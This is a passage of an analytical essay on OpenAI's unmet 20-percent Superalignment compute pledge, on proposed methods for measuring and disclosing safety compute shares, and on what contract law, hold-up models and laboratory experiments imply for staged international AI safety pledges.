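In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the team was to solve this within four years for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. It also promised the same share "over the next four years" to the problem as a whole, and expected many teams to contribute. The new team's work would add to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no reason for choosing 20 percent.

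The words "to date" in OpenAI's pledge meant that the 20 percent was measured against its compute as of July 2023. Suppose OpenAI's chips could then supply 100 units of compute a year and the company set aside 20. If its capacity later grew to 500 units, the same 20 units would be 4 percent of the total. Someone who remembered the pledge only as "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" would expect 100 units.

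The schedule was even less clear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the share. Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth. If the base were 100 units of compute a year, the team would get 80 units over four years under the first schedule and about 20 under either of the others.

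Kahn's report appeared on 21 May 2024, the same day that OpenAI joined other companies in promising "sufficient resources" for safety at the Seoul summit. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told him that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's leaders reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and teams could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The team still published a study of how a weaker AI model could control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI had just disbanded the team of about 25 after Sutskever and Leike left. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

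Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had reason to resent OpenAI. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

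In the summer of 2024, five senators asked OpenAI, in Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, to describe its steps towards dedicating 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research or, failing that, to give the actual percentage. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). On 1 August, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" would go to safety work throughout the company.

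Altman's version left out "secured to date", which made the base sound like all of OpenAI's compute and the promise sound larger. It also replaced superintelligence alignment with safety efforts of any kind, so filters for ChatGPT might now count. The announcement gives the broader wording some support, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also distinguished the new work from the safety of current products, so a later rule that counts product safety is hard to reconcile with the announcement.

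The New Yorker published the first reported estimate of the team's actual share in April 2026. In the article, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its compute at 1 to 2 percent of the company's total. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

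OpenAI's pledge was based on its 2023 compute stock, so the reported 1 to 2 percent has to be converted to a share of that stock. If capacity had grown fivefold by the time of the estimate, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would equal 5 to 10 percent of the 2023 stock. That would be enough for a promise of 5 percent a year, but far below 20 percent a year. For 2 percent to equal a fifth of the 2023 stock, capacity would have had to grow tenfold in the roughly ten months the team existed. If the reported share is right, OpenAI almost certainly fell short on the strictest reading, which is 20 percent a year. On the loosest reading, it could still claim until July 2027 that most of the compute was coming.

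Chip quality also affects the result. If a team has 10 percent of a company's chips, but each is a third as fast as the others, it has only about 3.6 percent of the company's computing capacity, though a report that counted chips would show 10 percent.

OpenAI had set an amount and the date of the baseline it would be measured against, but it set no schedule or rule for counting the compute, and it appointed nobody to set them. The people who decided how much compute the team received also had to find compute for products and for training new models. The pledge still benefited the company before it had delivered any compute. Leike told the New Yorker that it had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

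### How a company would measure its shares

A company can answer the senators' question only if it keeps the right records. Dean and Larsen describe four steps it could take to produce them.

In the first step, the company would log every job run on its chips and the chip-hours used. Dean and Larsen sort these jobs into research, customer use, internal use of models, and monitoring for misuse. For a research job, the log would include the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer use, it would also show whether the company later trains on the material. If a customer's terms bar the company from retaining data, the log would include the amount of text processed but no transcript.

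Next, the company classifies the jobs. It first converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. This would deal with the problem of the oldest cluster. AI tools and staff then sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Capabilities compute includes experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training more capable models, and internal use of AI that supports any of these. A project that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. The company also estimates how much of its capacity is idle, including spare chips, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use.

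The third step is disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. Besides the shares, the company would publish its method, the conversion rates between chips, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects. Each project's chance of selection would be proportional to its compute, so readers would mostly see the large ones. Dean and Larsen want companies to start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later to move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves, to avoid signing something false.

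In the last step, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that this baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

An error of that size would matter more for a safety minimum than for a capabilities cap. If the error were 6 percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might be using 26 percent, which is still far below 66 percent, while a company that reported using 4 percent for safety might be using none.

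### Several percentages from one disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the method with an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research. The capabilities share is 66 percent rather than 64 because it includes the 2 percent of compute for customer use that feeds back into training. The shares add up to 100 percent only if that 2 percent is separate from the 19 percent for other customer use.

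| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Suppose that all of the "other research" is safety research. Before the change, the company devotes 4 percent of its compute to safety. Counting the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse raises the share to 8 percent. Without the classifiers, safety is 5.9 percent of research compute (4 of 68 percentage points). Leaving idle chips out of the base raises the 4 percent share only to 4.3 percent.

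A looser counting rule would help the company more than any of these bases. Suppose that 10 of the 64 points for capabilities research go to projects that make models both more useful and more reliable. Dean and Larsen would keep all 10 under capabilities, because they want to limit anything that speeds up AI development. The company could argue that reliability is a safety matter and count them as safety research. Its safety research would then be 14 points out of 68, or 20.6 percent of research compute, without any change in how it used its chips. A treaty with a capabilities cap and a safety minimum might therefore need a third category for work that serves both purposes, with a rule for dividing it.

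The "other research" category could also be too broad. Dean and Larsen define it by its minimal effect on capabilities, so it might include projects unrelated to safety, such as a study of how customers use chatbots. This makes no difference for a cap on capabilities, but for a safety minimum the auditor would have to check that such projects were not counted.

After the change, research takes 30 percent of all compute and other research takes 11 percent, so other research is 37 percent of research compute. Measured in compute, the company would now pass Bengio's one-third. Part of the increase is real, since other research almost tripled, from 4 to 11 percent of all compute. The rest comes from the cut to capabilities research, which shrank total research compute. With that cut alone, other research would still have risen from 5.9 to 17 percent of research compute.

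The company moves 46 points of compute out of capabilities work, with 32 going to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to other research. It would still comply with the cap if all 46 went to customers, so negotiators who also wanted more safety research would have to add a separate minimum for it.

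## What contract law and economic models say about promises with the amount left open

Buyers and sellers also sign agreements that leave an amount, usually the price, to be settled later. If a dispute reaches court, judges have to decide whether the agreement is binding. Economists study how each side is likely to behave while the amount is open, which matters even if nobody goes to court.

### When the parties never agree on a price

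In 1921, the British government agreed to sell surplus tents from the First World War to a firm of contractors. The firm agreed to deposit £1,000 as security, and the two sides were to agree prices "from time to time" as the tents became available. The following year they failed to agree, and the government's Disposals Board said it no longer considered itself bound. In *May & Butcher Ltd v The King (Note)* (1934), decided in 1929, the House of Lords held that the two sides had never made a contract. English law supplied a reasonable price when a contract of sale did not mention one, so the firm might have done better with no price clause. Viscount Dunedin reasoned that this rule did not apply because the contract provided for the parties to agree the price.

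Dunedin accepted that parties may leave a price to somebody else, since the price then no longer depends on their agreement. The same distinction would matter for the invented clause about an "adequate share" of compute. If an expert panel decides the percentage, the parties get a number even when they disagree, but if the panel only proposes one for their approval, the number still depends on their agreement, as the price did for the tent buyers.

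American sales law more readily allows contracts that leave the price open. Nearly every state has adopted section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, and the New York State Senate's *Open Price Term* gives New York's version. If the parties meant to conclude a sale but left the price for later and failed to agree, the price is a reasonable one at the time of delivery. The same applies if they relied on an outside agency to record a price and it did not. If one side has the right to set the price, it must do so in good faith. But if the parties intended not to be bound without an agreed price, there is no contract, and the buyer has to return the goods. An American judge hearing the tent case would have started with what the two sides intended, and might then have asked what old tents were selling for.

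English judges have since moved closer to this position. In *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited v Citrosuco GMBH* (2025), a company agreed to supply a product made by washing orange pulp, at a notional 1,200 tonnes a year for three years. The contract fixed the price of 400 tonnes, while the other 800 were "at open price to be fixed" by the previous December. The buyer's needs fell, the parties never fixed the open price, and the buyer argued that this part was a mere agreement to agree. The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal found that both companies had meant to commit themselves to the whole quantity. It held that a reasonable or market price applied if they could not agree one.

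The result depended on the court being able to work out a reasonable price. Pulp wash has no open market of its own, but it sells for around 70 percent of the price of frozen orange juice concentrate, which does. Lord Justice Zacaroli said the strongest obstacle would have been the lack of an objective standard, because the parties must then have meant to remain free to bargain in their own interests. Safety compute lacks such a standard. A judge looking for a reasonable share would find figures put forward by researchers and OpenAI, but none of them is a share that independent parties regularly agree to.

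Drafters could supply a standard themselves, for instance that until the parties agree on a percentage, each must match the median share the ten largest developers reported the previous year. An arbitrator could calculate that number, but the developers would then have some reason to report low shares.

### Promises to negotiate

Parties who cannot promise an amount may promise to negotiate one. In 1987, Mr and Mrs Miles were selling a photographic processing business in London. They told two brothers, the Walfords, that they would end talks with anyone else if the brothers' bank confirmed it would finance a £2 million purchase. The bank did so, but the couple sold to another bidder at the same price. The Walfords, who put the true value at about £3 million, sued for the difference. In *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992), the House of Lords rejected that claim and left them only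 £700 for wasted expenses. Lord Ackner held that either side may leave negotiations at any time and for any reason, and called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

English lawyers still argue about *Walford v. Miles*. Mills and Loveridge, in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles*, argue that its reasoning is faulty, and Tompkinson and Bueno (2009), in *Enforcing agreements*, describe Court of Appeal decisions that distinguished the case and enforced clauses on good-faith negotiation. Lord Ackner accepted "lock-out" agreements, in which one side promises not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period, but the Walfords' agreement did not qualify because it had no end date. He also accepted that a promise to use best endeavours could be enforceable.

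A staged pledge could usefully include a counterpart to the lock-out. While waiting for a panel's percentage, parties could promise not to start any training run above an agreed size for twelve months. An outsider can check whether a party has kept that promise, whereas bad faith in a negotiation is hard to prove.

International law recognises a duty to negotiate in good faith only if states have accepted one. Bolivia lost its coast in a war with Chile that ended in 1883, and in 2013 it asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Chile had to negotiate sovereign access to the sea. Bolivia relied on about a century of statements. In minutes from 1920 Chile said it was willing to seek access for Bolivia, and in 1950 Chile said it was open to direct negotiation. The judges found by 12 votes to 3 that Chile had never undertaken a legal obligation to negotiate, the Oman Observer reported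 in *World court sinks Bolivia bid for sea access via Chile*.

In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), the International Court of Justice held that states are obliged to negotiate only if the words, subject and conditions of their negotiations show that they intended to be legally bound. The minutes of 1920 talks between Bolivia and Chile recorded Bolivia's foreign minister saying that the declarations made there created no rights or obligations. Holding talks, even repeatedly, does not create a duty to continue them.

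A state with a duty to negotiate must make the negotiations meaningful. It may not insist on its own position without considering any change, and it should pay reasonable regard to the other side's interests, but it does not have to reach agreement. The judges contrasted this ordinary duty with Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the court had read in 1996 as an obligation "to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament. Thirty years later, the nuclear powers still have no disarmament treaty, despite this stronger duty.

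What states owe each other under a staged pledge therefore depends heavily on the verb. If they write that they "intend to agree" a percentage, they probably owe each other nothing when the talks fail. If they "shall negotiate" one, they have to attend and listen to proposals. If they "shall adopt" one by 2028 and still have none in 2029, there has been a breach, though it may be hard to say which state is responsible. A tribunal could find the breach if the states had accepted its jurisdiction, but treaty law has no general rule like UCC section 2-305 that would let it choose a reasonable percentage.

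### Why an open amount can discourage investment

A promise without an amount can affect conduct before any deadline is missed, because a party may expect early investment to weaken its position in a later negotiation. Economists call this expected loss hold-up. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) model parties who cannot describe every future situation well enough for a court to verify which one has occurred. The parties can include a procedure for revising the terms, but they can also replace the contract whenever both prefer to. This limits what the procedure can commit them to, and in general they invest too little.

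Suppose that a state could spend 6 on better tools for testing AI models, and that the tools would cut the cost of meeting its future safety obligations by 10. The investment would gain it 4. But the parties have not yet divided the obligations, and once the other states see that this one can do safety work more cheaply, they ask it to take on more. It has already spent the 6, so it cannot threaten to save the money by walking away. If it gives up half the saving in the bargaining, it keeps 5, which is 1 less than it spent, so a state that expects this will not buy the tools.

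Hold-up doesn't prevent every investment. If the tools cost 4, the state would still buy them, because it would make a profit of 1. Only investments costing between 5 and 10 are lost. An investor may also benefit in other ways. If the tools cost 6 but also helped the state's companies sell safer products, a benefit worth another 2, the state would get back 7 after spending 6. Safeguards that customers want are therefore less exposed to hold-up than research with no commercial use.

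The parties can also remove the problem by agreeing on burden sharing first. If the state knows its obligation will not rise when its costs fall, it keeps all 10. The parties could instead pay half the cost of the tools, so that the state spends 3 and keeps 5. Early investment also carries some weight in English law. The Court of Appeal repeated an earlier ruling that courts are particularly ready to uphold an agreement with an open term when one side has already invested in reliance on it.

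*Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore 2004) treats a contract as a list of outcomes the parties will still consider. A long list keeps their options open but may weaken the incentive to invest, while a short list may strengthen that incentive but sometimes leaves them stuck with a poor outcome. A clause that requires only an "adequate" amount leaves almost every outcome on the list. If the parties instead agreed on a safety share between 15 and 25 percent, each would know to prepare for at least 15 percent, but they would have ruled out 30 percent even if later evidence favoured it.

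Someone also has to decide what the contract leaves open. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart calls the power to do so residual control and argues that the best allocation sometimes gives it all to one owner and sometimes splits it. At OpenAI, senior managers had this power over the Superalignment team's compute, including deciding what 20 percent meant.

### What happens before the later deal

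Climate economists have applied these ideas to countries that negotiate repeatedly. In Bård Harstad's *Climate Contracts* (2012), countries emit greenhouse gases and invest in cleaner technology over many periods. Their agreements can limit emissions but can't specify investments. Harstad finds that countries invest too little when an agreement is short or close to its end, because a country with better technology expects the others to demand deeper cuts from it next time. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2016) uses a related model to show that short agreements can leave countries worse off than no agreement.

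He proposes stricter limits for shorter agreements, with the limits tightening towards the end. If countries can also renegotiate, such an agreement can produce the best possible outcome in his model. Although the prospect of negotiation caused the problem, it helps here because a demanding limit applies if the talks fail. The country with good technology suffers least under that limit, so investing improves its bargaining position. On this reasoning, a staged pledge with a high default amount could encourage parties to prepare, while one with no default would give them a reason to wait.

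Delay can also lead parties to invest in the wrong things. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2011), Beccherle and Tirole study regions that set their policies knowing they will negotiate later. Each region already has a reason to pollute too much, because others bear most of the damage. The coming talks add a second reason, because a region that would pollute heavily if the talks failed can extract better terms. This raises emissions even after the deal. Beccherle and Tirole call one part of the effect brinkmanship. Another part comes from a region leaving others to make up for its own lack of effort.

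Two states that plan to negotiate a cap on capabilities compute can each gain by buying chips before the talks, even though both end up worse off if both do it. Suppose an agreement is worth 20 in total and each state would have 4 without one. The agreement adds 12, and if they split that equally, each ends up with 10. If the first state spends 3 on extra chips before the talks, and the talks then fail, the chips leave it 2 better off and its rival 6 worse off. Without an agreement, the first state would then have 6, before subtracting the price of the chips, and its rival would have minus 2. The agreement now adds 16, so the first state gets 6 plus 8, which is 14, or 11 after paying for the chips, and its rival gets 6. The rival has the same incentive to buy chips. If both do, neither gains a bargaining advantage, and each ends up with 7 instead of 10.

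The two problems can occur together. While the amount is open, a state may hold back from buying testing tools because others would share the benefit, and hurry to buy chips because they improve its position if talks fail. The closest defence is a standstill that starts when the parties sign, or a base year that predates the negotiations. OpenAI's pledge had a fixed base of this kind.

### What later information is worth

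The argument for leaving an amount open is that states can learn before they set it. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models states that do not know how an agreement will divide its gains but learn this once it is in force. The more uncertain they are, the more they benefit from a limited term followed by renegotiation. Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members agreed to an initial 25 years and then a conference to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

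Suppose the right safety share is either 10 or 30 percent of compute, with equal probability, and the parties will know which within a year. If they fix the share at 20 percent for five years, they miss the right figure by 10 percentage points each year, or 50 in total. If they use 20 percent for the first year and then switch to the right figure, they miss by only 10 in total, so deferring the final number is better here.

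The advantage shrinks if no interim share applies during the talks. Suppose the parties devote 3 percent to safety until they agree. They fall 7 points short each year if the right share is 10 percent and 27 short if it is 30, an average of 17. If they settle after one year, they still do much better than under the fixed share. If they need three years, their misses total 51 points, slightly worse than the 50 under the fixed share.

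Koremenos adds a second condition, that experience must be informative. She uses "noise" to mean changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, and more noise makes renegotiation less useful. A year without a serious AI incident might mean that 10 percent is enough, or that everyone was lucky. Suppose a panel always names 10 or 30 percent after its first year but picks the wrong one a quarter of the time, missing by 20 points. If harm grows with the square of the error, a 20-point miss does four times the harm of a 10-point miss, so on average the panel does no better than the fixed 20 percent, which is always off by 10. The panel could limit the harm by recommending a figure between 10 and 30 percent when the evidence is weak.

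The example also assumes that the right share stays constant, which is doubtful if algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues estimate. If the right share changes every year, one later decision is not enough, and the parties face hold-up each time they renegotiate.

### Incomplete agreements with more members

Hold-up is normally a drawback of leaving terms open, but it can also help sustain an agreement. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) compares climate agreements that settle both emissions and investments (complete agreements) with those that settle only emissions (incomplete agreements). Members of a complete agreement avoid hold-up, but most countries prefer to stay out and benefit from the cuts that others make. Far more countries may join an incomplete agreement.

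A large coalition signs a long agreement, which protects its members' investments because nobody expects to renegotiate soon. If one country leaves, the rest prefer a short agreement because they hope it will return at the next round. The short agreement exposes investments to hold-up again, so cuts become weaker and the country that left loses too. For example, a country that saves 5 by leaving and loses 3 from the smaller coalition's weaker effort will leave. If its departure would also make the others switch to a short agreement, and it would lose another 4 as a result, it will stay.

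Battaglini and Harstad's model supports leaving some terms out of an agreement, but not exactly staged pledges, because it also favors setting the headline number early. In the model, countries fix their emissions limits when they sign but don't specify how they will meet them. An equivalent AI agreement would cap capabilities compute without specifying which safety tools each state must develop. If the cap were left open, there would be no long agreement to protect anyone's investment, so a country could leave without losing that protection.

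Under pledge-and-review, each party decides its own amount. In Harstad's *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2023), every party proposes only its own contribution, and all parties must then accept the whole set. A party that offers very little risks rejection and delay. Because it does not know how much delay the others would tolerate, it gives some weight to their interests, and the more uncertain it is, the more weight it gives. The result is generally inefficient because the weights differ across pledges. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2023), a companion paper on the change from Kyoto to the Paris climate agreement, Harstad argues that pledge-and-review comes with smaller contributions but wider participation.

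An example with ten states shows why participation can make up for modest pledges. Each unit of safety work that one state funds is worth 1 to every state, and funding x units costs that state x²/2. A state that counts only its own benefit funds 1 unit, while one that counts all ten states' benefits equally funds 10. A state that gives the benefits of the other nine a weight of w funds 1 + 9w units. If all ten join a modest treaty and use a weight of one fifth, each funds 2.8 units, for a total of 28, far short of the ideal 100. If a stricter treaty attracted only three states, and they counted one another's benefits in full, they would fund 3 units each and the other seven would fund 1 each, for a total of only 16.

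The three-state treaty does better if the weight falls below about 0.07. In Harstad's model, the weight comes from the power to reject pledges, so an AI agreement whose reviewers can only comment on them would give a party less reason to go beyond its own interest. Experimenters have tried similar procedures with groups of volunteers.

### Which assumptions hold for AI compute

The models differ in what they treat as open, which explains much of their disagreement.

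| Model | Settled at signing | What it assumes about the parties | Fit with AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Hart | Some terms, with a way to revise them | They see each other's investments but cannot prove them in court | Good for data centres, weaker for research |
| Harstad, 2012 | Emission limits for a period | Visible investments, concern for the future, similar countries | Partial, because a few states hold most compute |
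| Beccherle and Tirole | Nothing until the later talks | Early moves change what happens if talks fail | Good for chip purchases |
| Koremenos | A first division of gains | Experience shows who gains | Doubtful while the technology changes quickly |
| Battaglini and Harstad | Emission limits, but not investments | Patient, similar countries that keep their promises | Poor, for the same reason as Harstad's 2012 model |
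| Harstad, 2023 | Each party's own pledge | Any party can reject the set; patience is uncertain | Depends on whether the agreement gives a veto |

Visibility is the assumption most likely to hold, though it holds better for some investments than others. Governments can see a large data centre, but they can much less easily see whether a company has found a cheaper way to test its models, and they cannot demand a share of a saving they do not know about. The regular disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would change that by showing negotiators which party could afford a higher percentage. The parties could reduce the risk of such demands by settling burden sharing before the first disclosure.

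States' patience is harder to judge. Long agreements appeal to states that care almost as much about the next decade as about this year. A government that expects a rival to reach decisive AI capabilities within two or three years will discount a promise of cooperation after that. In Harstad's pledge-and-review model, uncertainty about patience helps because it makes parties more generous, but in the other models impatience mostly hurts.

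Equal bargaining power is the least realistic assumption. The United States and China would have far more influence in talks on compute than the other signatories. In the earlier example, a state strong enough to keep 70 percent of its savings would collect 7 and buy the testing tools, while a weak state that kept 30 percent would collect 3 and not buy them. Unequal power may leave the largest investors fairly safe from hold-up but discourage the smaller states, which an international safety programme would also need. It would not prevent a race to buy chips before the talks, because the strongest states are also best able to buy them.

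None of these models includes an expert body that proposes the number. The parties bargain directly, and the investor loses because the others can base their demands on what it has already invested. A panel that calculated each share from a formula fixed in advance, such as total compute in a past year, would prevent this. If the formula used each party's current cost of safety work, the hold-up problem would return, because a party's investments would affect its share. States could also renegotiate the panel's figures afterwards, much as they bargained over forest credits after setting their Kyoto targets.

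## Laboratory experiments on pledges, reviews and uncertain targets

Economists can test some of these predictions by paying volunteers according to how they play a simplified negotiation. In most such games, each member of a small group has some money and decides how much to give to a common project. Everyone shares the benefits, so each player would like the others to pay, as each government might if the project were safety research.

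### Why a known total helps

In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips for the common project at €0.10 each, and up to 10 more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A group could buy only 100 chips at the lower price, so it needed at least 50 at €1 to avoid the loss.

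Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each. If the tenth player does the same, the chips cost her €6 and return €0.75, so she pays €5.25 to avoid losing €15. If she expects the others to buy nothing, she has no reason to buy any, because she can't reach 150 alone. Economists call this a coordination game because the players all prefer the outcome in which everyone buys 15 and only need to assure one another that they will. They could do so before buying, when each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.

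Now suppose a computer draws the required total at random between 100 and 200 after everyone has bought their chips. Once the group has 100 chips, each extra expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, she gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200, but no player gains from buying an expensive one herself.

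When the students knew how many chips their group needed to avoid the loss, eight of ten groups avoided it, and the average group bought 151. When the number needed was uncertain, the average group bought 77. Nine of the ten groups were sure to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of it. In another version, the number needed was fixed at 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. By analogy, governments may not have to agree on how bad an AI disaster would be, as long as they agree on how much it would take to prevent one.

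When the total was uncertain, pledges were a poor guide to what players did. Players pledged slightly more than when they knew the total, but 82 percent of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent when they knew the total. In a questionnaire, players said they had used their proposals to motivate others.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated at what range of uncertainty cooperation should fail. If the required total lies within a range of 10 chips, each expensive chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer, more than the chip costs. Over a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75. Including the €0.05 return, the incentive disappears at a range of 15.8 chips, which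 is the €15 loss divided by the chip's net cost of €0.95. They then tested three ranges between the earlier experiment's two extremes.

| Required total | Average group purchase | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that removed all risk of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
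| 100 to 200 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The first and last rows reuse the 2012 results, so this is only partly a new test. Cooperation broke down about where the formula predicted. When the range was 140 to 160, the best group bought 139 chips, one fewer than it needed to have any chance.

Negotiators do not always need to know the right amount to within a few percent. By the same formula, a loss of €100 instead of €15 would move the dividing line to about 105 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would fall inside it. States that feared a catastrophe could tolerate more uncertainty about how much safety work would prevent it, as long as each believed that its own contribution noticeably reduced the risk.

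Players also could not change the number in these games, whereas negotiators would choose a safety percentage. If a panel recommended 20 percent of compute, a state that devoted 19 percent would be in almost the same danger as one that devoted 20. The recommendation would help in the way the experiments suggest only if it reduced real doubt about how much safety work is needed. Otherwise the parties would have to set their own penalty for falling short. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions, which the Montreal Protocol used against states that stayed out.

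### What review changes

In Barrett and Dannenberg's (2016) *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, 195 students played in groups of five. Each group set a target, then its members pledged individually and bought chips in two stages. If the group bought 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of the loss fell steadily and reached zero at 100, the most a group could buy. In three of the four versions, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two buying stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's pay.

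Review mainly changed what players said they would do. They proposed group targets of about 92 chips when review came after the pledges or at the end, compared with 79 without review, and pledges rose with the targets. Average purchases rose noticeably only when the grades came at the end, to 19 percent above the level without review, and the average risk of the loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. Each of those versions had ten groups, so this difference could be due to chance. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and recommended combining it with other measures.

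Before anyone had bought chips, players gave better grades to those who had pledged more. At the end, among players who had bought the same number of chips, those who had pledged more got worse grades. If a panel reviewed AI companies' safety pledges only at signing, a company could therefore look good by promising a high percentage that it didn't expect to meet.

Review also had to offset the effect of players who gave little. Of the 39 groups, 11 had a better than even chance of avoiding the loss, and only one player in those 11 groups had bought five or fewer chips in the first stage. The six groups that were certain to lose averaged 1.7 such players each. Other players saw the low purchases and cut their own in the second stage.

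A newer experiment, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, added fines. In it, 371 people played online in groups of three for up to 18 rounds. Each chose how much to produce. Producing more earned a player more but raised everyone's risk of losing that round's income. After three rounds, some groups began pledging to limit production. They approved the limits by majority vote, and each player then chose whether to join. In some of these groups, members who exceeded their own limits paid a fine. In some, players also awarded each other reputation points.

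None of these rules lowered production, which averaged between 23.2 and 24 units per player in every version, while the best outcome for the group required 19.2. The pledges failed because they were too weak. The average limit was 25 to 26 units, more than players produced without any agreement, so most could comply without changing anything. Players complied in 90 to 98 percent of decisions, and more often when there were fines. Similarly, a company that already devotes 8 percent of its compute to safety could pledge 7 percent and report full compliance.

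### One number for all, or one for each

Players might do better if they negotiated a single number for everyone. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested this with groups of four whose members differed in money, costs and benefits. Any member could stay out of the talks. Those who joined negotiated in one of three ways, with binding commitments in the main version.

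In the first, each participant committed only to their own amount. In the second, participants proposed a list with a separate amount for each of them, and it took effect only if all agreed to the same list. In the third, each participant proposed one minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal was binding on all of them.

The lowest-proposal rule can give a selfish player a reason to raise her proposal. Suppose investing one unit costs a player 1 and pays 0.5 to each of the four members. If she alone invests another unit, she loses 0.5. Under the rule, if her proposal is the lowest and the others' are at least one unit higher, raising it by one unit makes all four invest another unit, so she receives 2 and pays 1.

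| What participants negotiated | Joined the talks | Average commitment, as a share of the best amount | Average investment, as a share of the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant's own amount | 83% | 40% | 45% |
| A list with a separate amount for each | 88% | 33% | 48% |
| One minimum for all | 82% | 73% | 83% |

The lists did poorly mainly because only 43 percent of negotiations over them ended in agreement. When participants agreed on a list, their commitments averaged 87 percent of the best amount. Bargaining over separate shares gave each player a reason to ask for a smaller one. The same could easily happen if states tried to agree on a different "adequate" share of compute for each party. The single minimum also outperformed the other two when nobody enforced the commitments, although enforcement helped it most.

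Del Ponte and colleagues point out that Schmidt and Ockenfels had no comparison group that made no commitments. The results therefore rank the three methods but do not show how much the weaker two achieved, if anything. Schmidt and Ockenfels's rule also works well only if every participant wants a substantial minimum. In talks on AI compute, a state that expected to win a race for more capable systems might propose zero, which would reduce everyone's commitment to zero. The players also invested in the same unit, so they did not need to agree on a base or counting rule.

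For a staged pledge, these results favour asking the expert process for a single rate. The process could propose help for poorer states separately, so that bargaining over who deserves an exception would not delay the rate.

### Resentment over terms left open

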